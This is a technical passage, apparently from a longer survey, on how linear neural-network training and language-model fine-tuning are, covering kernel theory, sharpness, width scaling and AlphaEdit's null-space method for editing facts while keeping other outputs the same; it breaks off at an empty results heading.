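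Above the limit, a real network doesn't necessarily diverge. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied a network with one hidden layer of n units and no nonlinearity. For a single input of 1 and a target of 0, its output f and neural tangent kernel λ follow exact equations:

f′ = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)·f

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

With n = 1, this is the product of two weights from the earlier example. In an infinitely wide network, the terms with 1/n vanish, so the kernel is constant and the model is linear. The table shows what the equations give for a network with 100 hidden units, starting from f = 1 and λ = 1, with a learning rate of 3.

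| Step | Output of the linear model | Output of the network | Kernel of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1.91 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.02 | 0.85 |
| 3 | −8 | −2.21 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 16 | −0.17 | 0.07 |

The linear model diverges. The network's error also grows at first, but this growth shrinks the kernel until it falls below 2/η, here 0.67, and the error then decreases. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. In their model, it occurs at learning rates between 2/λ and 4/λ, where λ is the initial value, and training diverges at higher rates. In experiments with ReLU networks, the upper limit was about 12/λ.

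The effect occurs even in very wide networks, given enough steps, so width alone doesn't keep training in the kernel regime. In practical networks, it usually takes fewer than 100 steps. The kernel measures the size of the output gradients, so when it falls this way, gradients stored before the edit no longer describe the network.

Training can also reach the stability limit gradually. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) showed that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, then hovers there while training continues to make progress. In its experiments, lowering the learning rate made sharpness start rising again immediately, until it reached the new, higher limit.

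*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level where it would settle and the effective learning rate lets it increase. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that sharpness measured on the full dataset can mislead when training uses small batches. An editor who trains on small batches therefore can't determine a safe step size from 2/sharpness alone.

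### Sharpness in language models

Measuring the largest eigenvalue of a large language model's Hessian takes too much computation. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead search along the next update for the smallest learning rate that would make the loss rise. They define critical sharpness as 2 divided by that rate, which they can usually find with only five or six evaluations of the loss.

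In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, critical sharpness fell early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the next training stage. Kalra and colleagues used much smaller batches than the original training and had to re-estimate the optimiser's internal state, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values. They also derive the stability limit for Adam with weight decay. At a common momentum of 0.9, this limit is about 19 times that for plain gradient descent, but it applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each weight.

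The rise matters for editing because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In two models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-weight model from checkpoints after the rate fell caused more forgetting than fine-tuning from earlier ones. They note that this evidence is correlational.

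They also compared learning rates more fairly than in the rotated-digits experiment, where the lower rate may have caused less forgetting partly because the network learned less. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights each and compared learning rates at the same training loss. Higher rates still hurt performance more on six tests of general ability and rotated the models' internal representations further. The higher rates may still have moved the weights further, because models can reach the same training loss at different distances from their starting weights.

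Much of the difference appeared in the first 100 steps. Along a single step, the representations changed roughly in proportion to the learning rate, but the reduction in loss levelled off, so a large step changes the representations more for each unit of loss reduction. Starting from a sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the rate. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest fine-tuning rate that doesn't harm performance on the new task. These runs used no projection, so they show how sensitive the models are but don't test how well a protected edit would do.

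Kalra and colleagues measure that sensitivity for a particular update by finding the smallest learning rate at which an update computed from the fine-tuning data raises the loss on other data. For OLMo-2 7B, when the fine-tuning data was mostly mathematics, this learning rate was about ten times lower for ordinary pretraining text than for the other tasks they tested. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data raised this threshold, and the measurements suggested that pretraining text should make up about 70% of the mix. In training runs of 16,000 steps, the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge came at 60% pretraining text and a learning rate of 0.00003.

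For a projected edit, this test needs a tolerance. If the update is perpendicular to the gradient of the protected loss, and that loss curves upwards along the update, any step raises the loss and the critical rate is zero. An editor can choose an acceptable increase ε and search for the longest step that stays within it. In the quadratic approximation, the update Δ can be scaled by up to √(2ε/ΔᵀHΔ). When an edit takes many steps, the editor should measure the increase from the original model, because allowing an increase of ε at every step would let the damage accumulate.

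## Network width and feature learning

Bennani and colleagues' proof holds for networks whose Jacobian stays constant. Very wide networks can come close to that, but the effect of width depends on how the developer adjusts the learning rate and output scale as the network grows. Width alone therefore doesn't make today's large models safer to edit by projection than small ones.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in 2022 that wider networks forget less, and Wenger and colleagues replied in 2023 that the advantage disappears if training goes on long enough. In *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), Graldi, Breccia and colleagues attribute both results to how far the network's internal features move during training.

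### A parameter for feature movement

A parameterisation is a rule for setting a network's initial weights, output scale and learning rate according to its width N, the number of units or channels per layer. Graldi and colleagues compare NTK scaling, which keeps the output scale and learning rate the same at every width, with the maximal update parameterisation (μP), which divides the output by γ = γ₀√N and multiplies the learning rate by γ².

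Dividing the output by γ makes its gradients γ times smaller, so a step at the old learning rate would change the output γ² times less. The higher learning rate compensates, so the output changes as fast as before, but the weights move γ times as far. In a network with one hidden layer, the change in each hidden unit's input is proportional to γ/√N. Under NTK scaling, γ is 1, so this change shrinks toward zero as the network widens. Under μP, the change is proportional to γ₀ at every width. Training is lazy when γ₀ is close to zero, and the features move substantially when γ₀ = 1.

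Graldi and colleagues set NTK scaling and μP to agree at width 64, so a network of width N under NTK scaling is the same as a μP network with γ₀ = √(64/N), which is 0.5 at width 256 and 0.125 at width 4,096. Widening a network under NTK scaling therefore also lowers γ₀, whereas μP lets an experimenter change width and γ₀ separately.

### The transition in forgetting

In the main experiment, Graldi and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. They trained six-layer ResNets on the tasks in turn, with five epochs per task and no projection. They measured forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 25%. An absolute measure would favour networks that never learned much.

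Wider networks forgot less under NTK scaling, but not under μP with γ₀ = 1, where the wider networks gave nearly the same results.

They then varied γ₀ and tracked how far the hidden activations on one task's images moved while the network trained on the others. Up to a critical value of around 0.1, the activations barely moved and forgetting stayed low. Above it, movement and forgetting both rose steeply. Average accuracy over all five tasks was highest near 0.1, because networks with a smaller γ₀ learned each task less well. The best γ₀ was the same at every width.

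More width reduced forgetting only below the transition. Above it, the supplementary results show forgetting increasing with width. The clearest evidence for this increase comes from a comparison with simulated networks of infinite width. At infinite width, the hidden units behave like independent draws from a single distribution, so the simulation can track that distribution instead of individual weights. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of examples, so Graldi and colleagues used only 30 handwritten digits and two tasks with differently scrambled pixels. As they widened real networks on the same data, forgetting fell towards the simulated value when γ₀ was low and rose towards it when γ₀ was high.

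The researchers do not know why the effect of width reverses. Above the transition, features did not move more in wider networks than in narrower ones, so feature movement alone can't explain the reversal. Preliminary measurements suggest that the combined loss over all tasks becomes more badly shaped in wider networks at high γ₀. The transition may also be steep partly because the learning rate in these runs rises with γ₀², which is probably too fast at the high end.

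The critical value of γ₀ also depends on the tasks, so 0.1 is not a general safety limit. When the scrambled-digit tasks shared more unscrambled pixels, the features moved less at every γ₀, and the transition occurred at a higher γ₀.

For two tasks and squared error, Graldi and colleagues give an exact equation for forgetting under continuous-time training:

rate of forgetting = −Σ (error on old example) × (kernel entry for the pair) × (error on new example),

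where the sum runs over all pairs of an old and a new example. It holds for any γ₀. It also shows how feature learning would undermine orthogonal gradient descent, which keeps the kernel entries for protected examples at zero only while its stored gradients are accurate. Graldi and colleagues did not test projection, so the size of this effect in their networks is unknown.

### How the parameterisation decides

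The theory behind these two rules comes from *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020). Yang and Hu consider every parameterisation in which each layer's scale, each layer's initial variance and the learning rate are powers of the width. Some of these parameterisations make training blow up, and others prevent the network from learning anything. For the rest, they prove that the infinite-width network either changes its last-layer features or follows kernel gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. They call this result the dynamical dichotomy.

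Both standard scaling, the default in common software, and NTK scaling lead to the kernel limit. Standard scaling does so because its learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable. Yang and Hu designed μP to make every layer's features move as much as stability allows. They computed both limits for Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word. The vectors for American cities and states stayed essentially random in the kernel limit, but the cities separated from the states in the μP limit.

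This result about standard scaling seemed to conflict with practice, since large models trained that way clearly learn features. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, trace the discrepancy to the loss function. With squared error, a learning rate that shrinks more slowly than 1/width makes the outputs grow without limit, and training collapses. With cross-entropy, the outputs still grow, but the loss depends on them only through the predicted probabilities, which can't exceed one. Training therefore stays stable at learning rates proportional to 1/√width, and at those rates the hidden layers learn features at any width.

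| Scaling rule (plain gradient descent) | Learning rate as width n grows | Movement of hidden features | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 1/n | Shrinks like 1/√n | Kernel |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 1/√n | Stays constant | Feature learning |
| NTK | Constant | Shrinks like 1/√n | Kernel |
| μP, in Yang and Hu's convention | Constant | Stays constant | Feature learning |

In language models of up to 1.4 billion weights, Haas and colleagues found that the best learning rate for plain gradient descent fell roughly in proportion to 1/√width. A developer who enlarges a model and retunes the learning rate, as most do, will therefore tend to keep it learning features. The number of weights in a model is weak evidence of whether it trained in the kernel regime.

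Scaling a network's output can also change its training regime, even at fixed width. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* with a network of 200 hidden units. When they multiplied its output by 30, the weights hardly moved while the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions that mattered for the task.

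Theorems that use width to guarantee low forgetting assume very wide networks. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* analyses ordinary training of a network with one hidden layer on K tasks with d-dimensional inputs. A width proportional to d⁸K⁴ is sufficient for its guarantee. With ten input dimensions and two tasks, d⁸K⁴ is 1.6 billion, before any constant factor. This is an upper estimate, and real networks may need far less. But the forgetting bound also contains two terms that don't depend on width, and controlling them requires enough data and early stopping.

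Depth tends to reduce linearity. Under both NTK scaling and μP, the kernel changes more in deeper networks. Graldi and colleagues found that forgetting also increased with depth, until the networks were so deep that they stopped learning the tasks properly. A modified rule that also scales each layer by depth removed this trend.

### Linearised copies of real networks

In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020), Samarin, Roth and Belius tested how well a linear model describes networks of ordinary size. They took two image classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet, and built a linearised copy of each from its first-order expansion at the random starting weights. They trained the originals and the copies with squared error, then repeated the comparison with wider versions of both networks. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, mostly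 from single runs.

| Network | Data | Original | Linearised copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet | Ten kinds of snake | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | Ten kinds of snake | 57.0 | 39.2 |

Widening the networks closed most of the gap on the easy digit images but much less of it on the photographs. The linear copies also fitted their training data badly, with the standard-width LeNet copy reaching only 42.9% on CIFAR-10, so part of the gap comes from the difficulty of training the linear model.

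Accuracy is a weak test here because two models can score the same and still disagree on many inputs. Samarin and colleagues also tracked the outputs on individual digits during training. The outputs of the original and its copy diverged immediately at the standard width but stayed closer together in the wider versions.

### How the kernel changes during training

Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, show that the kernel changes in structure as well as size during training. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units to tell odd digits from even ones. Its loss fell faster than it would have with the kernel frozen at its starting value, even when they scaled the frozen kernel up to the size of the final one.

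They explain this with a simplified model in which the features change in whatever way speeds up learning most. If K₀ is the starting kernel and y is the list of labels, the final kernel is

K₀ + γyyᵀ,

where γ is now the rate of feature learning. With labels of +1 and −1, the kernel entry for two examples rises by γ if their labels match and falls by γ if they differ. Training on one example then has more influence on the others in its class. An editor who stored gradients before training began would miss these new connections.

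Most of the change in a network's kernel happens early in training. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured the kernel of a small ResNet over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs, then slowly for the rest of the run, even when they held the learning rate constant.

They also trained the network normally for a while, then linearised it and trained only the linear model. Linearising after three or four epochs cut the test error to a third or less of the error from linearising at the random starting weights. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as normal training to the end. In the first few epochs, normal training did better than linearised training even at very low learning rates, so small steps did not make that early stage linear. Later, normal training at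 a low learning rate and linearised training gave similar results.

### Refreshing the features a few times

Goldwaser and Ge (2022), in *Understanding Sparse Feature Updates in Deep Networks using Iterative Linearisation*, asked how often a network needs to update its features to learn as well as usual. Their method computes the network's Jacobian, trains the resulting linear model for K steps, then recomputes the Jacobian at the new weights. This is ordinary gradient descent when K = 1, and the features never change when K is infinite.

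On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network reached 82.3% accuracy with ordinary training and 81.4% when the Jacobian was refreshed only once every five million steps. Across the experiments, 8 to 12 refreshes were enough to come close to normal accuracy. Networks whose Jacobian was never refreshed did worse and gained less from additional data. Solving each linear problem completely before refreshing also reduced accuracy, to 61.3% compared with 69.4% for ordinary training in the same comparison. Most of these results come from single runs, and the learning rates were very low.

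Goldwaser and Ge measured accuracy on the task the network was learning and did not check whether any earlier outputs stayed the same, so their results do not show that ten refreshes are enough to protect old behaviour during an edit. Refreshing also does not undo damage from earlier steps.

### The case for kernel models

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disputes the usual explanation that kernel models perform poorly because their features are frozen. An infinitely wide layer already contains every feature the network could learn, so the final layer can get the same effect as feature learning by giving more weight to the useful features. Sernau attributes the poor performance to the optimiser, since the usual kernel formulas describe plain gradient descent and most successful networks are trained with Adam.

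To test this, Sernau derived a kernel formula for a slightly modified Adam and used it to replace the blocks that process each word separately in a six-layer language model. The usual kernel did worse than ordinary blocks, even those whose features were also frozen. The Adam kernel closely matched the frozen-feature blocks at a range of widths.

The optimiser therefore accounts for part of the gap, but the experiment did not show the kernel model matching blocks that were free to learn features. Sernau expects that to happen at infinite width and leaves it to future work. The theoretical argument shows that training the final layer alone can stop only where updating the features would not help either, but this does not establish that it learns as much from the same amount of data. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends Yang and Hu's dichotomy to adaptive optimisers, so using Adam does not remove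 the distinction between the two limits.

Sernau's kernel model would not help an editor much even if it predicted as well as the actual network. Projection depends on the network's Jacobian staying nearly constant, and equally good predictions from a separate model are no evidence that it does.

### From random weights to trained ones

Yang and Hu's theorem describes training that starts from random weights. An edit starts from trained weights, so the theorem does not determine whether the edit will be close to linear.

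In one experiment, Graldi and colleagues divided TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, into five tasks of 40 classes each. At high γ₀, the networks' features changed a great deal during the first task and hardly at all during the later ones. Forgetting fell as γ₀ rose past a certain point, and wider networks forgot less. Graldi and colleagues suggest that the first task worked like pretraining, producing features that the later tasks could reuse. When each task had only two classes, the features kept changing on every task.

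An edit that can use a model's existing features may therefore be nearly linear, while one that requires new features may not be. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is often close to linear, but knowing a model's width is not enough to tell whether a particular edit is.

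## How linear the fine-tuning of language models is

Most researchers who have tested the linearity of fine-tuning wanted to predict how well a fine-tuned model would perform. A linear approximation can do this despite large errors on individual inputs, because many of them cancel out in the average. For example, two classifiers that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly can still disagree on up to 20% of them.

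Preserving particular outputs is more demanding, because any change left in the protected outputs after projection is the error of the linear approximation. That error can be small compared with the improvement on the new task and still be too large for the protected outputs. Most studies measure the error on the task the model is learning, but an editor needs to know it on the protected inputs.

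### Kernel behaviour in prompt-based fine-tuning

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and repeated each experiment on five random samples of the data. They turned every task into a fill-in-the-blank problem. To classify a review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank after the text, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

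They also computed the NTK at the pretrained weights and fitted each task with the kernel alone. The kernel did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 64 examples per class and plain gradient steps, the kernel reached 89.2% on the sentiment dataset SST-2 and fine-tuning reached 89.7%. On TREC, where the model classifies questions by type, the kernel reached 77.8% and fine-tuning reached 93.2%.

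Malladi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning was linear by putting the actual weight change into the first-order expansion and measuring the resulting model's performance. They also compared the kernel before and after training. Eight tasks consistently passed both tests, but the hand-set thresholds were loose. The expansion had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so if fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, a linear model at 75% would pass. The kernel's entries could change by an average relative distance of up to 2, which would allow a typical entry to triple.

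Malladi and colleagues' theory explains why the prompt matters. They prove that fine-tuning becomes linear in the limit of large width if wider pretrained models come closer and closer to solving the prompted task before any fine-tuning. The outputs then need to change little, which is also what makes training lazy in Chizat's condition. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which gave the model little information about the task. When they replaced the prompts with a new classifier on top of the network, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been only 3 points. The theorem does not cover an edit that reverses a confident answer, because the model's output starts far from the target.

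The learning rate also affects how linear fine-tuning is. On AG News, a dataset of news topics, the kernel solved the task but fine-tuning with Adam was not linear. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which they chose for accuracy and which was large enough to leave the kernel regime.

They also derived a kernel for Adam. Early in training, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by about the same amount. Such a step can change a protected output that a plain gradient step would preserve. Suppose the protected output has the gradient (2, −1) and the edit's loss has the gradient (1, 2). Their inner product is zero, so a plain gradient step leaves the output unchanged to first order. A sign-based step moves both weights equally, along (1, 1), which has an inner product of 1 with (2, −1), so the output changes.

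### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

Fine-tuning can be made more linear by keeping the weights close to where they started. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, do this by minimising

loss on the new task + (λ/2)·‖Δ‖²,

where Δ is the change from the pretrained weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their algorithm switches the penalty off whenever pulling the weights back would raise the task loss.

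They prove two bounds for squared error and gradient descent with very small steps. Let L be the fastest rate at which the outputs can change as the weights move, β the corresponding rate for the Jacobian, R the size of the initial error on the training data, and t the training time. If the penalty stays on throughout, then

‖Δ‖ ≤ 2LR·(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

and

gap between the fine-tuned and linearised models ≤ 2L²R·(1 + 4βR/λ)·(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

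The bound on distance levels off at 2LR/λ, however long training lasts. The bound on the gap keeps growing with time, and it is still about 2L²Rt when λ is very large. This is because the proof compares the penalised network with a linear model that trains separately and without a penalty. A strong penalty keeps the network's weights nearly fixed while the linear model keeps training, so the two can differ even if the network's output changes almost linearly with its own weights.

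An editor needs only the remainder for the update actually made, which is easier to bound. If training never raises the penalised objective above its starting value, (λ/2)·‖Δ‖² can't exceed the starting loss. The earlier bound of (β/2)·‖Δ‖² then gives

remainder ≤ β × (starting loss)/λ.

This holds for any nonnegative loss that doesn't depend on training time, but it still requires a proven β for the protected outputs.

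Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did not measure L or β, or establish the radius within which they hold. In an appendix, they moved the weights in random directions and measured the difference in output between pairs of inputs, divided by the distance between the inputs. This ratio hardly changed, staying at about 0.021 in one set of tests. But it measures the network's sensitivity to its inputs, and the bounds depend on its sensitivity to its weights. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect the penalty to help, but no estimate of how large the gap will be in a particular model.

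### The measured gap in RoBERTa

The experiments used RoBERTa-base with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B and A are two narrow matrices. At the rank of 8 used here, a 768 × 768 matrix needs 12,288 trainable weights instead of 589,824. Malladi and colleagues had proved that if ordinary fine-tuning is in the kernel regime, LoRA at a high enough rank has almost the same kernel.

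LoRA also adds curvature. In Malladi's version, A starts at zero and B at random values. If training changes them by δA and δB, the correction to W becomes BδA + δBδA. The linear approximation leaves out the second term, so even a network exactly linear in W would have a remainder under LoRA.

The table gives the results on SST-2 at one point in training. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical.

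| Penalty λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Output gap | KL divergence | Accuracy of fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6% |

A stronger penalty generally, but not always, brought the two models closer together. Removing the last of the penalty moved the weights much further but reduced the gap between them from 3.40 to 2.79. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, the gap was smallest at λ = 50 and largest at λ = 0, but it rose and fell in between.

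The gap also grows more slowly than a second-order error would. Between λ = 50 and λ = 0.1, the distance increased by a factor of 5.4 and the gap doubled, whereas a purely quadratic remainder would have increased about thirtyfold. One possible reason is that the linearised model has its own weights, as in the proof, so the measurement includes differences between the two training runs.

These differences are large for anyone who cares about individual outputs. If the KL figures are in natural units, 0.54 is roughly the divergence between predicting one label with 97% probability and predicting it with 50%. Even the strongest penalty left a divergence of 0.32, equivalent to 88% against 50%. A proved β would have to be very small to rule out such changes. To guarantee a remainder below 0.1, β could be at most 2.3 at the distance reached with λ = 50, and about 0.03 at the distance reached with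 no penalty.

The linear theory was more useful for forecasting accuracy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel on 32 training examples before fine-tuning and took its condition number, which is roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. When they trained one type of attention weight in three layers, accuracy on the four datasets rose as the condition number fell, from CoLA (condition number 2,320, accuracy 73.3%) to the IMDb film reviews (9.6 and 89.5%). On Yelp reviews, the kernel took about four minutes to compute, while fine-tuning took nearly 13 hours. The comparison covers only four datasets, and within a single dataset the condition number was a poor guide to which layers to train. But a forecast like this can succeed even when the linear model gets many individual predictions wrong.

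### Models with billions of weights

Several methods use linearity to avoid fine-tuning a model separately on every combination of datasets. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) first trains a model on all the data, then uses that model's gradients to estimate the result of fine-tuning on each subset. It reports that this first-order approximation held for twelve language models, though only near weights already trained on all the tasks.

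*Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) measured the approximation error in the outputs of six pretrained models at fine-tuning distances of 0.05% to 0.25%. On three Llama models with up to 8 billion weights, its estimates of fine-tuning performance had a correlation of up to 0.6 with the true results. A correlation of 0.6 may be enough to pick promising combinations of data, but it leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained.

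The largest models in these tests had 34 billion weights. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports negligible first-order errors on SST-2 and a coin-flip task for models with at least 7 billion weights. In its analysis, an approximation error of δ adds at most 2δ to the training loss of the estimated weights, plus a term for compressing the gradients. An error that is negligible for this purpose may still exceed the change an editor can allow in a protected output.

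Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of LLaMA-3-8B. Their method saves memory by computing gradients through only some of the positions in a text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the weights in every part of the network moved by less than 1.1% of their original size on average, even when gradients passed through every position. Yet accuracy rose from 57% to 74%, so a small relative change in the weights can change the outputs a lot. The total movement was just under 0.8%, about three times the largest distance in the *Efficient Ensemble* tests. If the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance, it could be ten times as large as in those tests.

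Small weight changes can still alter the kernel, so Kowsher and Chen measured the alignment between the kernels before and after training. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two kernel matrices, each written out as one long vector. With gradients through 100 positions, it was between 0.95 and 0.99 on BoolQ. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it was between 0.92 and 0.97, and nearly all the change came in the first of four epochs.

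An alignment of 0.98, the median on BoolQ, means that even after the best possible rescaling, the old kernel differs from the new one by about 20% of the new one's size. The measure also gives most weight to a few dominant directions, so large relative changes in the weaker ones hardly affect it. The kernel contains inner products of the network's hidden states at a given layer, while orthogonal gradient descent depends on the gradients of the outputs with respect to all the weights. The hidden states could therefore keep almost the same geometry while the protected gradient subspace rotated. Kowsher and Chen write that their results don't establish exact laziness, and they use the kernel theory to choose which positions to train.

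### A stability proof for wide transformers

A proof could replace such measurements if its assumptions held for real models. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves that the kernel of a pretrained transformer of width d changes by at most a constant times 1/√d during fine-tuning. The bound on the linear approximation's error shrinks at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Reducing either bound tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times the width.

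Malladi's theorem assumes that the pretrained model has almost solved the new task. Sun and Raskutti instead make an assumption about pretraining. They show that pretraining moves the weights of a randomly initialized network by at most a distance proportional to 1/√d. The Jacobian changes slowly throughout a region of that size around the initial weights, so it also changes slowly around the pretrained weights.

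The proof applies when pretraining was itself in the kernel regime. Language model pretraining probably doesn't meet this condition, because developers usually retune the learning rate as models grow, and Haas and colleagues found that this keeps the models learning features. A model that has learned features may still respond linearly to fine-tuning, but this proof wouldn't explain why.

The remaining assumptions are also restrictive. The transformer has no positional encoding, so it has no information about word order except from any masking. It scales attention scores by 1/d instead of the usual 1/√d. Its activation function must have a slope that changes smoothly, which excludes ReLU. Training uses squared error and gradient descent, with a learning rate proportional to 1/d.

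Even where all of this holds, the result bounds only the average error over inputs, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 could include an error of 1 on one input in 10,000. Certifying a particular output would require a bound that holds for that input.

Sun and Raskutti ran experiments on GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, but did not measure the linearisation error. Their two findings concern average performance. Tasks on which the kernel's eigenvalues decayed faster needed fewer training examples, and adding the weight changes from two separate fine-tuning runs gave a model that did well on both tasks.

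### Evidence about the outputs that should stay the same

The output errors measured in RoBERTa and the *Efficient Ensemble* models are closer to what someone editing a model needs than accuracy comparisons are. However, they cover only the task being learned and combine the errors on many inputs into one figure.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses the gradient and curvature of the pretraining loss to predict how much fine-tuning will raise that loss, then compares the prediction with the result. The prediction was close at low fine-tuning learning rates and became less accurate at higher ones. It was also less accurate for larger token budgets, and less accurate for models trained with AdamW than for models trained with a method that favours flat minima. It usually overestimated the increase, so an editor could use it as a cautious estimate, but it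 isn't a proven upper bound. Particular answers can also change while the average loss on pretraining text stays steady.

Kowsher and Chen also fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge alone and tested it on four other benchmarks. With gradients through every position, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 44% to 73%, but average accuracy on the other benchmarks fell by 6.6 points. With gradients through only 100 positions, the average fall was 1.5 points. With 10 positions it was 0.1 points, though the model learned less of the new task.

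They used no projection, so some of this loss may be a first-order effect that projection would have removed. To find out how much, they would have had to compare the output changes on the other benchmarks with those predicted from the gradients.

An editor can make a similar check on a projected update by applying it at full length and then at half length. If the update is perpendicular to every protected gradient at the original weights, the changes in the protected outputs should fall to about a quarter, provided the update is short enough for second-order effects to dominate. If the changes only halve, some first-order change remains because the stored subspace is incomplete or stale. The editor can run the same check on inputs left out of the protected set. If the changes in their outputs halve, their gradients lie partly outside the subspace.

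## AlphaEdit: editing facts in the null space of a layer's inputs

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind gradient projection memory (GPM), which protects the inputs to each layer, to editing facts in language models with up to 8 billion weights. The proof covers edits of any size but requires an exact null space, and the experiments used an approximate one.

### How a layer stores a fact

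AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method. These methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lower Assam", "is located in the country of" and "India", and replace the object by changing a few weight matrices.

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token (a word or part of a word) separately. The block's last step multiplies a vector k by a weight matrix W to give v = Wk. Locate-then-edit methods treat this multiplication as a lookup, where the key k encodes a fact's subject and relation and the value v encodes its object.

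To find the layers that matter for a fact, the editor adds random noise to the model's internal states, then restores them piece by piece and checks which restorations bring back the original answer. It then uses gradient descent to find a new value that makes the model output the new object. Finally, it changes W so that the old key produces the new value.

For many facts at once, the keys become the columns of a matrix K₁ and the new values the columns of V₁. MEMIT, an earlier method, chooses the update Δ that minimises

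‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²,

where K₀ holds the keys of facts to protect and V₀ = WK₀ holds their current values. The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the damage to the old ones. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁.

The two terms compete, so MEMIT usually accepts some damage to old facts in exchange for a better fit to the new ones.

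### The null-space constraint

AlphaEdit drops the second term and restricts the update instead. Suppose P is a projection matrix that removes every protected key, so that PK₀ = 0. If the editor adds ΔP to the weights instead of Δ, then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀ = V₀.

The layer's output for each protected key stays the same, however large Δ is and however many such updates the editor adds together. As with GPM, the argument extends to several edited layers. It requires K₀ to include the key of every token in the protected text, since W acts on all of them.

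K₀ has about 100,000 columns, from facts sampled at random from Wikipedia. Fang and colleagues therefore work with the much smaller matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, which has the same null space. They compute its eigenvectors, keep those with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix U, and set P = UUᵀ. The projector depends only on the protected keys, so they compute it once and reuse it for every edit.

The update then minimises

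‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²,

where K_p holds the keys of facts edited earlier. The second term is a regulariser that keeps the update small. The third discourages changes to earlier edits but doesn't forbid them, so edited facts have weaker protection than the facts in K₀.

### Results after 2,000 edits

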